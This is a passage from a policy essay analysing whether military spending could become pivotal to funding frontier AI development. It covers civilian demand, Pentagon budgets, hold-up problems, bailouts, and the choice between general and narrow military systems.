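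Bego thinks that after a market correction, money could move from frontier models to cheaper ones, many of them open-source models that anybody can download and adapt. Her precedent is DeepSeek's R1, an open-source Chinese model whose release in January 2025 caused a market panic. R1 was relatively cheap to train and only modestly behind American frontier models on most measures.

But the panic was brief, and if the projections for 2026 are right, infrastructure spending more than doubled in the year after it. The episode shows that a cheap competitor can scare investors, but it is weak evidence that they would stay away. Bego herself says that today's high spending may continue, especially if new uses bring in much more revenue.

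A crash could also slow American developers more than Chinese ones. US companies attracted about 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025. In China, the government supplied around $56 billion of an estimated $98 billion in AI investment, so development there depends less on private investors' confidence. This difference is one reason to expect the US government to consider a rescue.

### Developers and governments withhold dangerous capabilities

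Customers may also want to buy a model that its developer won't sell. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company decided not to release the model publicly, as Gertz and Kilcrease recount in *Who Will Make Money on AI*.

That restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and described it as a "Mythos-level" model. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

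According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration, which had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known.

The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had worked with regulators and added an automatic filter to block attempts to exploit software.

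By November, Anthropic had stopped restricting the whole model and restricted only certain uses. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in either field can apply for Mythos. Google has been more cautious with Gemini 4 Carbon. In late October it first offered the model to selected cybersecurity defenders, and according to Franzen it had not widened access by 9 November.

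Anthropic's case suggests that a developer can sell most of a dangerous model's capabilities while restricting access to the rest. Anthropic offers the restricted part to security and biomedical organisations, so it did not become a military market. But the arrangement depends on governments accepting imperfect safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model that fully resists attempts to get around its rules. A government that insisted on full resistance could keep every frontier model off the civilian market and still buy one for itself.

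The June order also showed how suddenly users can lose access to a model. Anthropic received it at 5:21 in the afternoon and had to disable both models at once. Testers for the Remote Labor Index lost access to Fable 5 after completing 218 of 240 projects.

### Developers want the next model for themselves

Frontier developers' own research staff are a civilian customer that is very hard to satisfy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at a time, and whose use is growing faster than that of the company's other teams. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

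The agents still have plenty of room to improve. They complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and they fail at about 75% of the complex coding jobs involved in running models for users, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Some researchers use as much as $23,000 of AI a day, and the median is $2,400 at list prices, according to OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026).

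Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. A laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would use $600 million of AI a year at those prices, four times what Anthropic expected to earn annually from the Pentagon. List prices exaggerate the cost to OpenAI, which runs its own models, but this is still a lot of demand from such a small group.

It also resembles the military demand in premise 2. Developers fear falling behind their rivals too, so "good enough" means little to them.

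However, a developer earns no revenue from using its own systems for research. To cover its costs, a company like OpenAI needs outside customers, or investors who believe that better research will lead to products people buy. Internal demand can therefore help a developer get through a period of weak sales, but only while customers or investors keep funding it.

### How likely is each route?

Cheaper models are already good enough for most everyday tasks. This alone is unlikely to leave the next generation or two without enough civilian money, because there is still so much valuable work that models can't do well, and they are improving at it quickly. A shortfall is more plausible for later generations. If each generation costs more to build while cheaper models keep catching up within months, developers will have to recover a growing sum in the same short time.

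Medicine and other heavily regulated fields will almost certainly adopt new models slowly. That alone is unlikely to make demand for the most capable systems narrow, since software firms and the developers' own laboratories can use a new model within days.

A retreat by investors is the hardest of the four to predict and could do the most damage. A fall in AI share prices within a few years would not be surprising. A fall deep and long enough to stop frontier development is much less likely, because the strongest developers could fund slower development with revenue from existing models.

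Restrictions on particular capabilities already exist and will probably spread as models become more dangerous. A lasting ban on selling frontier models to civilians looks unlikely after the events of June, but a serious attack using one could quickly change that.

Premise 1 is most likely to come true through the first and third routes combined. Civilians would still want the next model and pay a good deal for it, but not enough to cover its cost before a cheaper model caught up, and investors would no longer make up the difference. This is case B, in which a fairly small military payment could decide whether the model gets built.

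## Could military customers alone sustain the development of transformative AI?

Military customers alone could probably support one frontier developer of today's size, if the US government decided to spend on AI the way it spends on aircraft. They could not replace the civilian money behind the whole industry, and they would soon fall short if the cost of each new generation kept doubling. No military customer spends on that scale yet. The US government, including its civilian agencies, commits about $2.9 billion a year under AI contracts.

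In the marginal version of the claim, though, a military only has to cover what civilians leave unpaid.

### A test for the pivotal buyer

A buyer is pivotal if developers would not build the next generation without its payments. Let C be the cost of the next generation, including the return that investors require. Let V be the most that civilian customers would pay for it, on top of what they would pay for existing models, and let M be the same amount for militaries. The military is pivotal only if

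V < C and V + M ≥ C.

In this table, civilian money alone is not enough, and military money makes up the difference. The figures are invented, and only civilian demand changes from row to row.

| Illustrative case | C | V | M | V + M | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian demand suffices | $50 billion | $70 billion | $5 billion | $75 billion | The developer builds with or without the military |
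| The military tips the balance | $50 billion | $46 billion | $5 billion | $51 billion | The developer builds only with military money |
| Both together fall short | $50 billion | $30 billion | $5 billion | $35 billion | The developer does not build |

If development costs $50 billion and the military would pay $5 billion, military money is pivotal only if civilian demand is at least $45 billion and less than $50 billion. That range is as wide as the amount the military would pay. So someone who thought every level of civilian demand from zero to $100 billion equally likely would give the military a 5% chance of being pivotal, or a 25% chance if it would pay $25 billion. If the cost rose to $250 billion and the military would still pay $5 billion, civilian demand would have to come within 2% of the cost for military money to make a difference.

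M is the most the military would pay, so the actual price may be lower. In the middle row, the developer needs at least $4 billion from the military, and the two sides can bargain over the remaining $1 billion.

If the military is the only customer, V is zero and the military has to pay all of C, which in this example is ten times what it was willing to pay.

### The cost of a generation and the size of defence budgets

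Developers don't publish a figure for C, but current spending suggests its size. The whole industry's investment is the upper end of the range. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, at up to $828 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total without SpaceX at $720–740 billion, of which the four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

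This spending has grown very quickly. Bego gives a minimum of $300 billion for 2025. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the investment company Vanguard, shows large cloud firms spending $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, an increase of 87%.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $413.1 billion for procurement and $343.7 billion for research, development and testing for fiscal year 2027. Much of this was one-off money that the administration wanted Congress to approve separately. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, puts the regular part at just under $260 billion for procurement and just under $220 billion for research.

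| Annual amount | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by five technology firms, 2026 | up to 828 |
| Pentagon procurement and research, full 2027 request | 757 |
| The same, without the one-off money | just under 480 |
| Pentagon request for all aircraft and related systems, 2027 | 102 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | 70 |
| US federal AI obligations | 2.9 |

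Five firms therefore plan to invest more in a year than the Pentagon requested for buying and developing all its equipment. The Pentagon's full request, an ambitious $1.45 trillion, was 44% above the 2026 budget, and Congress had not passed it by early September.

But the $828 billion greatly overstates C. Much of it pays for data centres that run existing models or do ordinary computing, and several competing developers share the rest. Anthropic's expenses are a better guide to what one frontier developer costs. At $70 billion a year, they equal about a fifth of the Pentagon's full research request, or two-thirds of its request for aircraft. A military-only developer would save the cost of serving millions of civilian users, but it might pay more for chips because fewer customers would share the cost of designing them.

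So the US could afford one such developer if it made frontier AI one of its largest military programmes. Keeping up with later generations would be harder. If the annual cost doubled with each generation, it would rise from $70 billion to $560 billion in three generations, which is more than the regular budget request for all procurement and research. But costs may not keep doubling. Vanguard's chart shows forecasts of cloud firms' spending levelling off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

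A collapse in civilian demand would also lower C for a while. Bego notes that earlier crashes left unused infrastructure that others could buy cheaply, and that a crash might make it easier for militaries to hire AI engineers. But AI chips lose value quickly, so the military might get one generation of hardware at a discount and then have to pay full price for the next.

### What happens when the military is the only customer

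A military may not get a model even if it values the model at more than its cost, because of what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose the Pentagon is the only possible buyer and informally offers $60 billion for a model that costs $50 billion to develop and $2 billion to run. Once the developer has spent the $50 billion, it can't get the money back. If the Pentagon then cuts its offer to $10 billion, the developer is still better off accepting, because it gets $8 billion after running costs instead of nothing. A developer that expects this will not spend the $50 billion.

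Civilian customers protect a developer from much of this, because thousands of separate buyers cannot easily agree to cut their offers together. In the middle row of the first table, the Pentagon could hold up only the last $4 billion. A government that wants another model in two years also has a reason to treat its supplier fairly, though a weaker one if the officials who cut the price expect to be out of office by then.

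US defence suppliers seem to suffer more from erratic budgets than from deliberate price cuts, but the effect on investment is similar. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* urges the armed services not to change their requirements and orders dramatically from year to year. It says that one-off funding undercuts the "stable signals" that encourage companies to invest. Fiscal year 2025 was the first in which the US military operated on a stopgap budget for the entire year.

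Slow buying makes this worse. Almost a year after Congress passed a large one-off defence package in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. If a developer expects $60 billion and receives it two years late, investors who want a return of 15% a year value the payment at only about $45 billion, which is less than the $50 billion the model cost. The delay can also hurt the buyer, because a cheaper model may have caught up with the one it ordered.

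Some of this is a matter of contract law, which the government could change. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, and found that they consider the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They prefer quick awards and terms that both sides can adjust during the work. Traditional defence contracts tend to fix the requirements at the start, which is a poor fit for a technology that changes every few months. The thesis recommends wider use of "other transactions", which are more flexible agreements that US law already allows.

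Export limits can shrink the market further. Suppose a model costs $50 billion to develop, the US military would pay $30 billion for it, and allied militaries would together pay $25 billion. Sales to all of them would cover the cost, but the developer couldn't build the model if the US government forbade exports. The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models showed that the government will impose such limits at short notice. Allies that want sovereign systems may also decline to buy American models, even if their own systems are more expensive or perform worse. But Bego points out that the US government's AI Action Plan promotes exports of American AI to friendly countries, so a complete ban on sales to allies seems unlikely.

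### Rivalry has no obvious stopping point

A military measures its systems against a rival's, so its demand has no natural limit. If two countries start at $10 billion a year and each insists on spending 10% more than the other, one moves to $11 billion, the other to $12.1 billion, and so on. No amount satisfies both, so they stop only when one gives up, they agree to stop, or they run out of money.

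Fear can also raise a budget quickly. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) opens with a statement by President Trump that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion because of "these very troubled and dangerous times". Politics limits such increases as much as economics does. The Senate committee estimated that its own bill, at about $1.07 trillion, equals 3.22% of the US economy, well below the Cold War average. Raising that share to 5%, which Trump asks of NATO allies, would add about $590 billion a year, still less than the five technology firms plan to invest in 2026.

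Rivalry raises spending on whatever commanders think wins wars, so more military money does not necessarily mean more money for frontier AI. At the moment, commanders want missiles. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the same bill, lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts to increase production of nine munitions. That is fourteen times what the whole federal government commits each year under AI contracts. Militaries could sustain a frontier developer only if they feared falling behind in general AI at least as much as running out of missiles.

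### Guaranteed purchases and direct funding

The munitions contracts also show how a government can avoid the hold-up problem. A manufacturer will not build a new production line for an order that may disappear next year, but the investment becomes much safer if the government commits to several years of purchases.

For AI, the Pentagon could sign a contract before development starts to pay $60 billion for a model that passes agreed tests. It could not then cut the price without breaking the contract. The tests would be hard to write because they would have to describe abilities that no system has yet. The Senate committee also warns against using multiyear contracts for programmes that "lack design maturity or proven production ability", which would include a model that nobody has trained yet.

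With direct funding, the government pays for researchers and computing as the work proceeds, so it doesn't have to define success in advance. Suppose a $50 billion project has a 70% chance of success. Under a purchase guarantee, the developer would need a promise of at least $71.4 billion to break even on average. The government's average cost would then be $50 billion, the same as under direct funding, but investors rather than taxpayers would lose the money if the project failed. Investors usually want extra payment for taking such a large risk, so the guarantee would probably cost the government more. However, a developer that is paid whether or not it succeeds has less reason to control its costs.

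Direct funding on this scale is possible. The Chinese government put about $56 billion into AI in 2025, though not all of it was for military purposes. In the US, the Department of War requests $102.5 billion in one-off funding for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*. That is more than Anthropic spends in a year, but it is only a request, and it covers a much broader category than frontier models. A developer would also need similar funding again the following year. The Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-off requests into regular funding, which suggests that at least some in Congress see the problem with one-off funding.

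### Would the state buy AI or build it?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take over the development of AGI rather than remain a customer. In his account, investment in AI grows a hundredfold, the resulting systems can do any cognitive job, and no great power can compete militarily without them. The government therefore starts something like the Manhattan Project. Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred leading researchers move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster goes up at record speed.

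Maxwell Tabarrok accepted the premises about investment and military importance but rejected the conclusion. He pointed out that a B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but the government does not have to own power stations to keep the bomber secret. It can leave the early steps of production open and protect the last few. He considered nuclear weapons an exception, because the government controlled so much of their supply chain and was almost the only customer.

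The disagreement depends partly on how much a military must add to a model before it is useful in war. Tabarrok thought it would have to add a lot, citing Aschenbrenner's own evidence. On a test of real programming tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone but 14–23% when another company's software guided its work. If AI needs that much help and secret military data as well, the government can buy the model as it buys electricity and keep only the secret parts to itself.

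This evidence is dated, because a model that can find unknown flaws in other people's software, as Anthropic's Mythos did in April 2026, is closer to being a weapon when its developer supplies it than GPT-4 was. Yet by November Anthropic was selling the same kind of model to the public with safeguards, which is roughly what Tabarrok would have expected.

Some of his readers made a better objection, that the software around a model is easy to copy but the computing cluster is difficult and expensive to build. One said that a few engineers at his start-up had built a good version of that software in a few months. A rival who cannot build a cluster could still steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the finished model. Chips and weights are therefore choke points that a government has good reason to guard, much like uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons, whereas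 electricity has no comparable choke point.

This is a convincing case for government control over chip exports and for strict security at AI companies, but a weaker one for government ownership, because a government can impose both measures on private firms. Another reader thought that officials might seize a project once they saw human-level systems working. That is possible, but others expected the knowledge and computing power to be so widespread by then that seizing one company would give the government only a short lead.

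Buying the model is also cheaper than taking over its development. In the case where the military tips the balance, the government can get the model by contributing as little as $4 billion. If it takes over development and keeps the result secret, it loses the civilian revenue and has to pay the full $50 billion. To choose that option, it would have to believe that private companies could not deliver the same thing for less. This would be true even if, as Aschenbrenner could answer, a government that thinks its survival is at stake will pay whatever is necessary.

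By December 2026 the US had not begun such a project. Aschenbrenner's forecast may still come true, since the period he named has only just started, but so far the government has preferred to regulate private developers and buy from them. Project Stargate, a plan announced in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, was a public–private partnership rather than a government laboratory, and Bego describes it as apparently dormant.

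A third possibility, part-ownership by the government, came up in 2026. In June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, which Anthropic stayed out of, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. A few weeks later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company. Donated shares would not bring the developers money for the next generation of systems, and 5% would not normally give the government control, but it would give the government a direct financial interest in the companies' survival.

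### Would governments rescue the industry?

Bego argues that governments may come to see AI companies as too big to fail for strategic reasons. If the market can no longer pay for all the infrastructure, a government afraid of losing the AI race might pay some of the cost. This would let high spending continue longer than commercial revenue justifies. She does not expect military sales to make up the shortfall, because they are still far too small to offset the industry's capital spending.

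There is also a financial motive for a rescue. Bego cites estimates that investment in AI may have kept the US out of recession in 2025. The boom now depends more on debt. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of the five big spenders except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending.

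The companies have at least considered government help. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter and so not a neutral source, says that OpenAI's finance chief publicly called for a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt. Altman has denied that OpenAI is trying to become too big to fail.

Opposition to bailouts was already forming in late 2026. On 28 October, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a resolution against rescuing AI companies or the financial firms exposed to them (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). They want failing companies to go through bankruptcy instead. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Schiff (2026)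 promises that taxpayers will not save the industry or its investors.

These promises may not last. The House resolution would not be binding, and in 2008, by Schiff's account, officials first insisted that the trouble in mortgage lending was contained, then asked Congress for a bailout, which members of both parties reluctantly approved. Schiff notes that banks, insurers and pension funds are now financing data centres, often through structures that hide who would bear the losses. If those losses threatened people's pensions, the government would find it much harder to refuse help than it would today.

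But the government could protect banks and pension funds while letting AI companies go bankrupt and their data centres pass to new owners. It could also buy the models and hire the researchers it considered strategically important. It could do all this without funding the next generation of models. Replacing even a quarter of the $828 billion would cost $207 billion a year, almost as much as the Pentagon's regular research request. Bego adds that a collapse centred on large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, would not necessarily reduce interest in more specialised defence AI, because many mature AI products need little of this infrastructure. A government could therefore keep buying such products without rescuing the frontier developers.

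In a severe downturn, the government would therefore probably support at least chips, data centres and a few companies that officials consider essential. It is very unlikely to provide enough to keep the whole industry spending at its 2026 rate. Whether a smaller rescue made the military the pivotal buyer would depend on which department paid for it. A Treasury loan might come with conditions about jobs or repayment, while a Pentagon contract would come with military requirements.

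## Would a military customer pay for general systems or for narrow ones?

Military requirements can be very specific. If an army needs software that steers a drone to a tank, it can order only that, and the purchase will do little to advance general AI. Whether it would rather have a general system depends on how many uses it has for AI, what a separate system for each would cost, and who else has paid for the general one.

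### The cost comparison

Let G be the cost of developing a general system, and let a be the cost of adapting it to one military use, which includes connecting it to the right data and testing it. Let s be the cost of building a narrow system for one use. With n uses, the general system costs G + na in total and the narrow ones cost ns. The general system is therefore cheaper when

n > G / (s − a).

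This holds only if s, the cost of building a narrow system, is greater than a, the cost of adapting the general one. If a is greater, each extra use makes the general system a worse buy.

Suppose G is $10 billion, a is $50 million and s is $300 million. The general system saves $250 million on each use, so it needs 40 uses to make up for its development cost.

| Number of uses | Narrow systems | General system, military pays G | General system, civilians have paid G |
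|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3 billion | $10.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 40 | $12 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| 100 | $30 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion |

If civilian customers have already paid for development, the general system saves the military money even for a single use, as long as a is below s. The developer will want a fee, but in this example the general system would still be cheaper than a narrow one at any fee below $250 million per use. Competition between developers should keep the fee well below that.

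Civilians may also pay only part of the cost. If they cover $9.5 billion of the $10 billion, the military pays the remaining $500 million, which two uses are enough to justify. If they cover nothing, the military needs all 40 uses to justify the cost. The broader civilian demand is, the less the military has to pay for general AI and the easier that spending is to justify.

This is awkward for the military-demand argument, because its first premise is that civilian demand will be narrow. The savings also limit what the military would contribute in the pivotal-buyer test. With 20 uses, a general system saves the military $5 billion, so it would pay at most that much towards development, and civilians would have to pay the other half. The military would pay more only if it wanted something no narrow system could do.

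The real numbers could be very different. Classified networks and weapons testing may make adaptation expensive. If the adaptation cost a were $250 million, the general system would need 200 uses to break even. A military that already has one general model also gains less from the next. If the new model handled only five more uses, it would save the military at most $1.25 billion.

### Which military tasks gain from generality?

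For some uses a general system saves nothing, so the number of uses alone does not determine whether a military customer would pay for one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating "military AI" as one thing. It separates systems that support decisions, control weapons, assist operations or handle administration, and argues that a criticism of one type may not apply to another. Similarly, generality may be valuable for one type but not for another. The sorting below is a rough judgment.

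| Task | Better fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone under jamming | Narrow | The software has to run on a small, cheap chip and react at once |
| Recognising targets | Mostly narrow | The military knows most categories in advance and can collect images of them |
| Logistics | Both | Forecasting demand for spare parts is a fairly stable problem, but rerouting supplies after an attack is not |
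| Analysing intelligence | Mostly general | Material arrives in many languages and formats, and analysts keep asking new questions |
| Cyber operations | General | Each target runs different software, and an attack can take many steps of reasoning |
| Planning | General, if the military trusts it | Plans draw on politics, geography and common sense, but are hard to test before a war |

Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so the drone has to cover the last stretch without the pilot's control. A frontier model in a distant data centre cannot help, because the jamming also blocks the drone's link to the data centre. The model might still have helped engineers write the drone's software beforehand.

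A customer can also get breadth by combining narrow systems. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation as using some models to find vehicles in satellite images and others to pick out people and places in text. Users can then question the combined data in plain English. Clearview AI's product only matches faces against a collection that the company puts at 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Clearview has offered the product to Ukraine, although Wood and colleagues consider its reliability unclear.

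Cyber operations are the strongest case for a military customer paying for general systems. Anthropic's Mythos, which found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, is a general model. Civilian customers already pay for most of the underlying skill, because they want models that understand and repair code.

The military tasks that gain most from a general system, such as intelligence analysis and office work, tend to resemble civilian jobs, so the military can often wait for civilians to pay for development. Steering a drone through jamming has few civilian equivalents, so the military has to pay for that itself, but a narrow system is enough. The main exceptions are offensive cyber operations and war planning, where a military might want more from a general model than any civilian would pay for.

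### What the Pentagon is buying

The 2026 budget request was the first to list autonomy separately. At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked for the total request for AI, and a senior official answered with the figure for autonomy, $13.4 billion. Of this, $9.4 billion, or 70%, was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion was for surface vessels, and $210 million was for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software and other technology that lets these machines work together.

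The official transcript lists $7.34 million for underwater systems, but DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* quotes the same official as saying $734 million, which fits the total much better.

A remotely operated aircraft need not contain any AI, so $13.4 billion is a poor measure of AI spending and an even poorer measure of demand for general systems. The same briefing mentioned $200 million for automation and AI to speed up audits of the Pentagon's accounts, and a general model might well be useful for that work.

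The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That would be about 240 times the group's 2026 budget of $225.9 million. The group replaces Replicator, an earlier drone programme. Jules Hurst, the acting budget chief, called the group a "pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works on integration, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

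The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of drone spending.

| Part of the 2027 drone request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics, including leased sites and container platforms | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
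| Personnel, exercises and training | 4.3 |

The software line is about 8% of the total, and the comparable share in the 2026 autonomy request was 9%. The two requests cover different things, so the amounts don't show how fast spending would grow. But in both years most of the money was for equipment and the people and supplies that support it.

The same document requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The money would pay for government-owned computing, some contractor-run facilities, regional centres near military commands and computers in containers that troops can take into the field. This request is better evidence of demand for general AI, since large models need this much computing and drones mostly don't. The plan also includes a "strategic training core". But the same computers can train and run narrow models, and a military that buys the computers has not yet paid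 anyone to develop the next frontier model.

Two smaller budget lines concern AI more directly. The department wants $500 million for projects that include cyber operations, intelligence reporting and maintenance, all of which could use a general model. It also wants $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", the details of which are classified.

Congress may never approve most of this money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's 2027 request is the second in a row to assume that Congress will pass a separate bill for one-off defence spending. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if Congress refused.

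The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, by contrast, has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. This includes an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group, which is between 5% and 6% of the group's request. The committee treated missile defence more favourably. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in November on the committee's cut to that programme, but the bill still moves $9.4 billion, more than half of the programme's one-off request, into regular funding.

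The Pentagon is also reorganising around drones. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set the command's start date as 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law.

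The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons that cost more than the drones lost destroying them. A customer with that aim wants cheap drones, so it has little reason to put expensive computing on board. Its planners could still use a general model at headquarters.

### The case for narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could surpass people at practically every task without anyone building one general agent to do them all. He imagined a large collection of services, each with a bounded job. One of those jobs would be to develop new services, so a customer with a new problem could order a service for it. He gave translation as an example of a safe and potentially superhuman service. A translation system can draw on wide knowledge of the world and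 still only translate.

Drexler concluded that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what specialized AI services provide. He also thought that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. On this view, a commander could take superhuman advice on each part of a campaign and stay in charge of it.

Automated development makes narrow systems cheaper. If s fell from $300 million to $100 million while a stayed at $50 million, the general system would need 200 uses instead of 40 to be the cheaper choice. But automation would probably make adaptation cheaper too. If s and a both fell to half their original values, the threshold would be 80. At present, frontier developers use general models to automate development, so a military that wants cheap narrow systems may still depend on somebody else's general one.

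The political scientist Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. A weather model can estimate the chance of rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes a judgment about how much you mind getting wet. As machine learning makes prediction easier, data and judgment become more valuable.

Companies can supply both because they work within stable institutions, such as common data standards and enforceable contracts. War has much less of either. Major wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deceive, and commanders and politicians disagree about their aims.

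Lindsay then compares war with eight conditions under which machine learning works well, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A task suits automation when it has many past examples and clear feedback, changes slowly, and does not need long chains of common-sense reasoning. War meets none of these conditions. Only tolerance for error seems easier to meet, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss, but they would not accept the same error rate in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Lindsay therefore expects AI to work best where military organisations have already made a problem stable, often in logistics, administration and intelligence.

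His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. The designers had to guess what enemy missiles and decoys would look like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Military programmers normally fix such mistakes in the field. Parnas recalled helicopters taking programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for such repairs.

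Lindsay gives good reasons to expect fewer successful uses of AI in war than in business, which makes a general system harder to justify. But his evidence doesn't clearly favour narrow systems over general ones. If software is trained for one fixed task, an enemy can defeat it by changing the task, and Reagan's missile defence also had a single purpose.

### General agents and unfamiliar situations

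When Lindsay wrote, he could describe all the AI attracting attention as narrow prediction and call artificial general intelligence science fiction. Developers now sell single models that do many kinds of computer work, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen very fast.

This is strong evidence against Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value. It also weakens Lindsay's point about long chains of reasoning. It does less to weaken his points about data and judgment, because a freelance client supplies a clear brief and the necessary files, which an enemy would not.

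Part of Drexler's model still holds. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable and as Mythos, with different restrictions. If the Pentagon gave one general model 40 tightly restricted jobs, it would have something close to 40 of Drexler's bounded services, built from a general system at a cost of G + 40a.

Enemies also create situations for which nobody trained a system, and this can change the cost comparison. Suppose that each change in enemy tactics forces the military to rebuild its narrow systems at the full cost s, or to adapt the general one again at cost a. After k changes, the general system is cheaper when

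n > G / ((k + 1)(s − a)).

With the original figures and three changes, ten uses are enough instead of 40. This estimate probably favors the general system too much. Rebuilding usually costs less than starting again, and Ukraine's drone makers have shown that firms can update narrow products quickly. A general model can also fail in unexpected conditions, and some changes, such as a new kind of jamming, may require new hardware whatever the software.

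The writer Gwern Branwen offered a different argument against limited systems in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent acts on its own. Branwen argued that agents act better because they don't have to wait for a person, and learn better because they can choose which data to gather and how to use their computing time. Competitors will therefore tend to replace tools with agents.

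War is a strong case for the first advantage. If 100 drones attack at once and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception, approving them all takes almost 17 minutes. But an agent can have just one task, like a drone that completes its attack after losing contact with its pilot. For weapons, then, Branwen's argument supports autonomy but doesn't settle whether the system should be general or narrow. The second advantage is more closely tied to generality, because a system that decides for itself what to look up and which tools to use can take on unfamiliar work. That ability matters more in intelligence and cyber operations than in missiles.

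A military might also buy a general system it doesn't need. Lindsay points out that armed services and contractors gain from overselling AI, while the cost of a bad purchase is spread widely. Parnas met people who said they knew the missile-defence software could not be built, but wanted the project to continue because it might fund some good research.

### Pentagon planning for artificial general intelligence

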